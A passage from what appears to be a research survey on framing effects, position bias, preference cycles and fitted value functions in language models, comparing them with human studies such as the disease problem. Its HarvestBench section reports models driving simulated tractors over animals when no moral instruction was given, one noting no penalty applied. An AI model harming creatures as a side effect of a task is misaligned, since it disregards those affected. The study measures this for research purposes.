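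Tversky and Kahneman showed this kind of mistake with money. Of 150 people who made two choices, one about gains and one about losses, 73 per cent picked a combination that was worse than another they could have had. When the researchers added up the combinations for a different group, nobody picked the worse one.

### A large replication and the "at least 200" objection

The effect has replicated well in people. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, gave the problem to 2,058 Americans, who answered on a scale from 1 (strongly favour the certain programme) to 6 (strongly favour the gamble). The average was 2.85 when the wording gave the number of survivors and 3.84 when it gave the number of deaths, on opposite sides of the 3.5 midpoint. When the same people answered again a few weeks later, the averages were 2.83 and 3.76. Each person saw the same wording both times, so the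 repeat shows that the difference is stable but not how many individuals would answer differently under the other wording.

The psychologist David Mandel objected that the two wordings may not mean the same thing. People might hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The certain option would then be better under the first wording than under the second, and switching would be sensible. In Mandel's experiment, the share choosing the certain option fell from 58 per cent under the first wording to 26 per cent under the second, but only from 59 to 43 per cent when he added the word "exactly". In another experiment, he found the usual effect among people who said they had read the number as "at least", but not among those who said they had read it as exact. However, people reported their reading after choosing, so some may have picked the one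 that justified their choice.

Mandel's comparison had only about 38 people per group, and the reduction from adding "exactly" was not statistically significant. *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013), a blog post by Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, repeated the comparison with about 98 people per group and found a strong effect even with "exactly". It also reports that when their colleague Uri Simonsohn used materials with that word in a class of 250 students, 63 per cent chose to save 200 people for certain, but only 25 per cent chose to let 400 die. The "at least" reading may contribute to the effect in some people, but it doesn't explain most of it.

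### Six models and four scenarios

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) collected 11,519 choices from models that answered without reasoning first. The four scenarios put at risk 600 people in an outbreak, $600,000 in a reserve fund, 600 units of city equipment in a storm, and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option always saved a third for certain, and the gamble saved everything or nothing. The gamble's chance of success was one in three for the people and the equipment, and between 10 and 50 per cent for the money and the forest.

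The original scenarios described the outbreak and the fund as gains, and the storm and the wildfire as losses. Comparing only those would have mixed up the effects of wording and topic, so the researchers added a version of each scenario with the opposite wording. The outbreak's safe option, for example, became "400 people will die for certain". The main comparison uses both versions of each topic, with 30 runs per version. The gap is the percentage of runs in which a model chose the safe option under the gain wording, minus the percentage under the loss wording.

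| Model | Safe choices, gain / loss, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

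When given no further information, every model was less likely to choose the safe option under loss wording. Four of them switched to preferring the risky option, as people do, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose the safe option most of the time. The gap between gain and loss wording also changed when the scenarios were paraphrased. Across the original scenarios and two paraphrases that kept the gain or loss wording, it varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

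In other runs, the models could read two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing. The cards covered topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. Every gap was smaller with two cards than with none, but only 2 of the 18 gaps with cards were reliably within the researchers' practical threshold of 10 points. GPT-4o-mini's gap grew again as it read more cards.

The gaps could have shrunk even if the information didn't make the models less sensitive to wording. Most details on the cards counted against the gamble. In the outbreak, for example, the gamble would take two weeks to have any effect. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so any push towards safety would narrow the gap by changing their choices under loss wording. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, so a model that read several could see both wordings.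 The prompts differed too, because models without cards answered at once, while the others chose their cards first. A set of cards balanced between the two options would help separate these explanations.

### The outbreak compared with money, equipment and land

Chandramouli and Gernand break down their results by scenario only for runs with cards. The gaps below come from their counts of safe choices, combined across the three card limits.

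| Model | People | Equipment | Money | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49 | 47 | 12 | 31 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16 | 7 | −1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53 | 40 | 79 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 19 | 2 | 4 |

The fairest comparison is between people and equipment, because both scenarios give an exact one-in-three chance. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o responded to the wording almost only when lives were at stake. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded about equally for lives and equipment. Gemini's response to the wording seems to depend on whether the chance was exact or a range, not on what was at risk. GPT-4o-mini was most sensitive to the wording when money was at stake. These models therefore share no tendency to treat lives differently, and an average over the four topics is a poor guide to their choices about lives.

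The outbreak's two wordings also give different information, since one states only how many people are saved and the other only how many die. The loss version doesn't specify "exactly 400", so Mandel's objection could still apply to models.

The researchers gave the same cards to 198 students at Penn State in October 2026. When students had opened no more than one card, they chose the safe option in 69 per cent of gain-worded decisions and 49 per cent of loss-worded ones, a difference of 19 points before rounding. There was no clear difference after they had opened more. But every student saw the outbreak and the fund first, always as gains, then the storm and the wildfire, always as losses, so topic, order and fatigue could each explain part of the 19-point difference. Students also decided how many cards to open. None of them saw the outbreak worded as deaths, so the 1981 experiment and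 its replications are a better human comparison for choices about lives.

### Advice that changes with the wording

People usually consult a model for advice, and they may mention only the chance of success or only the chance of failure. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether this affects the advice, using 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and legal disputes. One version of a prompt might say that a treatment has a 60 per cent chance of a positive health outcome, and another that it has a 40 per cent chance of not leading to one. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

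The recommendation changed in 32.4 per cent of the 6,644 complete groups of prompts. Only 0.63 per cent of groups switched directly between yes and no. Most changes went from uncertain to no (1,301 groups) or from yes to uncertain (681) when the wording mentioned failure. The share of groups that changed ranged from 22 per cent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Random variation explains little of the change. In a smaller test with three of the models, repeated answers to the same prompt disagreed 7 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for answers to opposite wordings.

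The effect is the opposite of the one in the disease problem, where loss wording makes the gamble more attractive because the alternative is a certain loss. In the advice prompts, only the risky action has a stated outcome, so mentioning failure makes that action look worse. Prospect theory's account of the disease problem therefore doesn't explain the advice results. A model might also treat a mention of only the chance of failure as a sign that the user has doubts. That would be a reasonable inference in conversation, but a weak basis for changing advice about a treatment.

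In the smaller test, stating both probabilities in the prompt cut the rate of changes from 34 to 7 per cent, while telling the models to ignore the wording cut it only to 23 per cent. For choices about lives, the equivalent would be to say that 200 people will live and 400 will die, which would also remove the "at least" reading.

### Whether reasoning removes the effect

Ge and colleagues found that wording money gambles as gains or losses had little effect on reasoning models' choices, but affected conversational models' choices more than it affected people's. The conversational models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also responded to wording in the card study.

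Reasoning models may still respond to the wording of the disease problem. In the money gambles, one option always had the higher expected payoff, so a model that calculated it had a reason to choose the same option under either wording. In the disease problem, both options have the same expected outcome, so wording could still decide the choice. Advice prompts give a model even less to calculate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models that barely responded to wording in the money gambles, changed its advice in 33 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' groups.

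### Familiarity with a famous problem

The disease problem appears in many textbooks and papers, so models may have learned the usual human answers to it. This could explain why GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, after reading cards, responded to wording almost only in that problem. Its explicit mention of deaths could also explain this. Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither explanation.

Familiarity can't explain everything, because conversational models also responded to wording in Ge and colleagues' money gambles, which the researchers designed to differ from the classic ones. Models also don't reproduce every famous human result. Toubia and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini imitate each of their participants, using the person's other survey answers. The imitations showed the disease effect. But in the Allais problem, another well-known demonstration of inconsistent choices about risk, they all chose the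 less risky option, while people were split.

A model that knows the problem might also have learned that the wording shouldn't matter, and so respond less to wording here than in an unfamiliar case. Testing this requires new numbers as well as a new setting. All four scenarios in the card study kept the original pattern of 600, 200 and 400, so a model may have recognised even the storm scenario.

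### What wording does to a fitted risk attitude

If a researcher records every outcome as lives saved and uses the stated probabilities without adjustment, choosing 200 certain survivors over the gamble implies an exponent below 1, while choosing the gamble over 400 certain deaths implies an exponent above 1. Combining answers to the two wordings can therefore make a model look as if it values every life equally. Across the four topics, GPT-4o-mini chose the safe option 83 per cent of the time under gain wording and 23 per cent under loss wording. The average is 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from an indifferent chooser, though the model was far from indifferent under either wording.

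One remedy is to count outcomes from the reference point that each wording suggests, then check whether the same exponent fits both. This wouldn't be enough for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, because a curve that flattens in both directions predicts mostly gambling under loss wording, and they mostly chose the safe option. They may have a separate preference for certainty, although in the money and forest scenarios the midpoint of the stated range also slightly favoured the safe option.

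Other changes of context also affect models' choices. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the attitudes to risk that models endorsed in general questions with their choices in specific scenarios. The rate at which a model followed a given principle differed between the two by an average of 47 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some scenarios changed the probabilities or the stakes, which can be a good reason to choose differently, so these figures don't measure inconsistency alone.

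Researchers could measure the effect of wording in lives. For each wording, they would vary the number of people the certain option saves until the model picks that option half the time. The two numbers would differ by 50 for a chooser that follows the 0.88 curve. Both would be almost exactly 200 for a model that used the wording only to break ties.

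## Whether fitted values are stable and predict behaviour

Rewording a question can reverse the attitude to risk fitted to a model's choices, so it isn't clear how far to trust a fitted value function. A useful function should predict choices that weren't used to fit it, and it should stay much the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options. It should also predict what the model does when nobody asks for a preference. A function can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

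### Predicting choices left out of the fit

In June 2026, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested how well fitted utilities predicted the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were numbers of people of a given religion or nationality saved, numbers of animals saved, and political policies. The researchers fitted utilities to each model's choices on 95 per cent of the pairs, then checked how often those utilities predicted its choices on the other 5 per cent. Mean accuracy was 0.944, ranging from 0.889 to 1.000 across the 28 combinations of model and topic.

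Some of these choices were easy to predict. In the religion set, every model's three most valued outcomes saved 1,000 people and its three least valued saved one, so always picking the larger number would probably have predicted the choices well. Accuracy was highest for that set, at 0.986, and lowest for the policies, at 0.921, which had no numbers to compare. Within each religion, species or country, the fitted utilities almost always rose with the number saved.

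The result is good evidence that these models prefer saving more lives to fewer, but it provides little evidence about the shape of the value function, because any rising curve gives a higher value to the larger of two groups from the same country. How often a model picks the larger group would be more informative, but the accuracy score takes into account only which option has the higher utility. A harder test would leave out every choice involving a particular number of lives, for example by fitting the curve to choices about 1, 10 and 1,000 lives and then predicting choices about 100.

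### One ordering or several

All the curves discussed so far assume that a model has one ordering of outcomes, with some noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues that many models' choices look more like a mixture of several orderings.

A mixture of orderings can produce a cycle even if each ordering is consistent. Suppose three rescues rank A, B, C by the number of people saved, B, C, A by the victims' youth, and C, A, B by the chance of success. If a model uses each ordering for a third of its answers, it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A model with a single value function can't produce that cycle, however noisy its choices are.

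Chawla and colleagues looked for circular preferences in seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, city populations and isotope half-lives, and chose which of two Moral Machine characters a car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every combination of model and task, a single ranking with random noise could not explain the choices, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

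They then hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them. Allowing up to five orderings usually predicted the hidden pairs as well as or better than a single ordering, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-life tasks. On the Moral Machine task, the effective number of orderings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.6 for people, 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The DeepSeek figure is doubtful because it is almost at the limit of five, and the method recovered known orderings less well in simulations with five orderings.

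A model may produce several orderings without having several sets of values. On the population task, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third of 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. That looks like confused knowledge, and confusion could also explain some of the disagreement on moral tasks.

The Moral Machine comparisons involved one person against another, so they don't show whether models mix orderings when numbers of lives differ. If they do, a single curve could badly understate scope sensitivity. For example, a model might go by number in 70 per cent of its answers and by youth in the other 30. It would save ten adults over one child 70 per cent of the time, and 1,000 adults over one child just as often. A curve fitted to those answers would give 10 and 1,000 lives nearly equal value, although the model decides most answers by number alone.

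### Position, access and language

The usual correction for a model's bias towards one letter is to average its answers over both orders of the options. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that this can also hide the fact that a model's answers don't depend on what the options say. In July 2026 they asked nine models to choose between two options in 18 dilemmas about values, 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. Averaging gives a 50 per cent preference for each option, the same result as for a model that is balanced between them.

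Won and colleagues call a dilemma *position-locked* if the same letter wins in both orders. The table shows how many of the 18 dilemmas were locked under three ways of accessing the model, including an ordinary client program, such as Anthropic's command-line tool, and the developer's programming interface.

| Model | Client program | Programming interface | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
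| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 18 | – | 4 |

If a model were indifferent, about six dilemmas would look locked by chance. The locks for Opus and DeepSeek in the first column are therefore real, but Sonnet's might not be, and nothing in the other two columns clearly exceeds chance. GPT-5.5 had no locked dilemmas.

The access route also changed which side some models favoured. Opus's choice rates differed by an average of 31 percentage points between the client program and the programming interface, and its preferred side changed in 4 of the 18 dilemmas. GPT-5.5's rates differed by less than one point in the same comparison. Opus refused to choose in 10 per cent of runs through the programming interface but never through the client. Adding a typical system prompt for an AI agent eliminated those refusals.

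Translating the dilemmas from Korean into English moved eight models' choice rates by about 20 percentage points on average, and each model's majority choice changed on two to six dilemmas. With 40 answers per dilemma, sampling noise would account for at most about 9 points. With reasoning enabled, Opus reasoned before 21 per cent of its answers in Korean and 78 per cent in English.

None of these dilemmas varied the number of lives, and a large enough difference in numbers might outweigh a model's habit of answering "B". The habit is most likely to distort close comparisons, such as ten people from one country against ten from another, which help determine exchange rates. A study that reports a near-tie in such a comparison should also report how often the model chose the same letter in both orders of the options.

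### When averaging creates an order

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' choices form a ranking. Five models without reasoning, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness and loyalty. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices.

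In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted the direction of every preference. If coin flips had decided the 21 preferences in each set, this would happen in only about one set in 416. But the model followed the ranking at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order in which the two wrongs appeared changed the ranking, or the violations of it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of them, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked harm to physical wellbeing as the worst wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other.

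When the researchers averaged each model's choices across severities and orders, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 90% | 70% | 40% |
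| Scenario 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 55% | 65% |

Both scenarios contain a cycle, but their average gives the consistent order A, B, C. A value curve fitted to answers pooled from several scenarios could look orderly for the same reason. Researchers can check for this by fitting the curve to each scenario separately before pooling the answers.

Wasson and colleagues also tested whether mixtures of rankings could reproduce the measured probabilities exactly, and found that they could for only 13 of the 60 sets. Chawla and colleagues tested only whether a mixture predicted better than one ordering, which it can do without fitting exactly, so the two results need not conflict. The mixture model also has no term for wording or option order, so some of its orderings may partly reflect those.

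### Lives as a reward for good writing

Even a stable ranking might describe only how a model answers questions about preferences. To test this, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* offered outcomes from its fitted rankings as prizes. The same seven models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a given nationality or religion from a terminal illness.

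Each comparison used two versions of the same writing task, one offering a prize from the top third of that model's ranking of outcomes and the other a prize from the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece of writing was better without seeing the prizes. If the utilities worked as incentives, the more valued prize should have produced better writing.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
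|---|---|
| High-utility prize against low-utility prize | 51.2% |
| Plea to make a maximum effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% |

The percentages leave out ties. The 51.2 per cent is indistinguishable from chance, and a larger gap in utility between the prizes didn't raise it. The models wrote no better even for the chance to save 1,000 people than for a competition with no stated prize. Letting them reason before writing their essays made no difference.

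The effort plea shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. But more than half of the high-against-low comparisons were ties, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Most prompts also included an instruction to focus solely on the topic, which might have led the model to disregard the prize. Harmful prizes made the writing worse under much the same instructions, though, so the models weren't ignoring prizes altogether.

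The study concludes that choices in a questionnaire aren't evidence of goals that drive a model's behaviour. This is persuasive about how hard a model tries, but less so about the advice it gives, because a model asked where to send a rescue ship needs only to choose, not to try harder. Earlier work by Slama and colleagues, which the study cites, found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations, but that the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A curve fitted to rescue choices might therefore predict a model's advice about rescues but not how well it writes an appeal for them.

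Two other experiments tested models in settings between questionnaires and ordinary work. Abels and colleagues fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the last round of economic games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model won for itself. The size of the errors for the partner's winnings and for environmental outcomes depended on the game and the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, and all 20 tended to avoid questions that asked for an ethical judgment. A model forced to answer questions about lives may therefore be answering a kind of question it would have avoided if it could.

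### Animals in the path of a tractor

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) tested nine models on a task in which the harm was a side effect. Each model drove two tractors on a simulated farm and tried to bring in as much corn as possible. When an animal blocked the route, the tractor stopped and the model could drive over the animal with no penalty, swerve around it, or take a long detour. Swerving usually used 2 units of fuel out of about 200.

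One version of the instructions said the team would be scored on its crops, its cooperation and its morality, without defining morality or mentioning animals. It also told the model to act as it thought a moral agent should. The other version left out morality. The table shows how often each model drove over an animal in its path.

| Model | Moral instruction | No moral instruction |
|---|---|---|
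| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small (no reasoning) | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini (no reasoning) | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Five of the six reasoning models ran over fewer than 6 per cent of the animals when given the moral instruction, but all six ran over more than 84 per cent without it. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, which damaged the tractor, so misunderstanding the controls doesn't explain these results. The instruction didn't work well without reasoning. With reasoning turned off, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran over 94 per cent of the animals even with the instruction.

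Other text in the prompt could weaken the instruction. Four bullet points about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, raised the rate from about 3 to 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from about 4 to 39 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neutral text of the same length had no such effect. The moral instruction also did not reduce how much corn the models took from a neighbour's field. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the instruction worked for animals because the game stopped and spelled out the choice, whereas the neighbour's crops only appeared in the list of places to harvest.

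The models were prompted to act as though the consequences were real, and real instructions to AI agents often leave out things that matter. These are reasons to doubt the objection that the models were right to treat a game as a game, especially when the scoring omitted animals. DeepSeek V3.1's written reasoning included the point that the instructions listed no penalty for driving over a pig.

The experiment counts against any single exchange rate between an animal's life and fuel. GPT-5.6 Terra nearly always used extra fuel to spare an animal under one set of instructions and never did under the other. Within the moral version, the amount of fuel needed still affected some models' choices. Sonnet 5 drove over animals 17 per cent of the time when swerving took 1 unit of fuel and 39 per cent when it took 8. The simulation didn't vary how many animals a swerve would save, but it easily could.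 Putting one sheep in the road on some trips and ten on others would show, without a questionnaire, whether a model uses more fuel to save more lives.

### Checking a model against people

Some researchers fit values to models to learn about human preferences, so the fitted values must also match people's choices. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's choices with those of a broadly representative sample of 2,907 Americans. The study showed them pairs of short life stories that varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other features, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. It concerns trade-offs within a single life and doesn't involve numbers of lives.

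The first two rows of the table are rates of agreement, converted from the study's correlations. The last two are the weight on each feature divided by the weight on income, scaled so that the human value is 1.

| Measure | People | GPT-5.4, direct answer | GPT-5.4, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a random person | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Agreement with own earlier answer | 74% | 92% | 94% |
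| Value of a longer life in income | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Value of avoiding hardship at work in income | 1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, partly because its own answers were less noisy. Reasoning improved these predictions slightly but moved the fitted values further from the human ones. A model can therefore get better at predicting which option people choose while getting worse at estimating the rate at which they trade one good for another. The same could happen with an exchange rate between lives, so the rate needs to be checked separately even when the model predicts held-out choices accurately.

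The researchers collected GPT-5.4's answers before publishing their survey, so the model couldn't have learned the results from its training text. This would be hard to ensure for the flood, trolley and disease problems, because their human results are widely available online. The prompt told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American, so, as with Raiyan's role-play prompts, its answers may differ from the advice it would give without that role.
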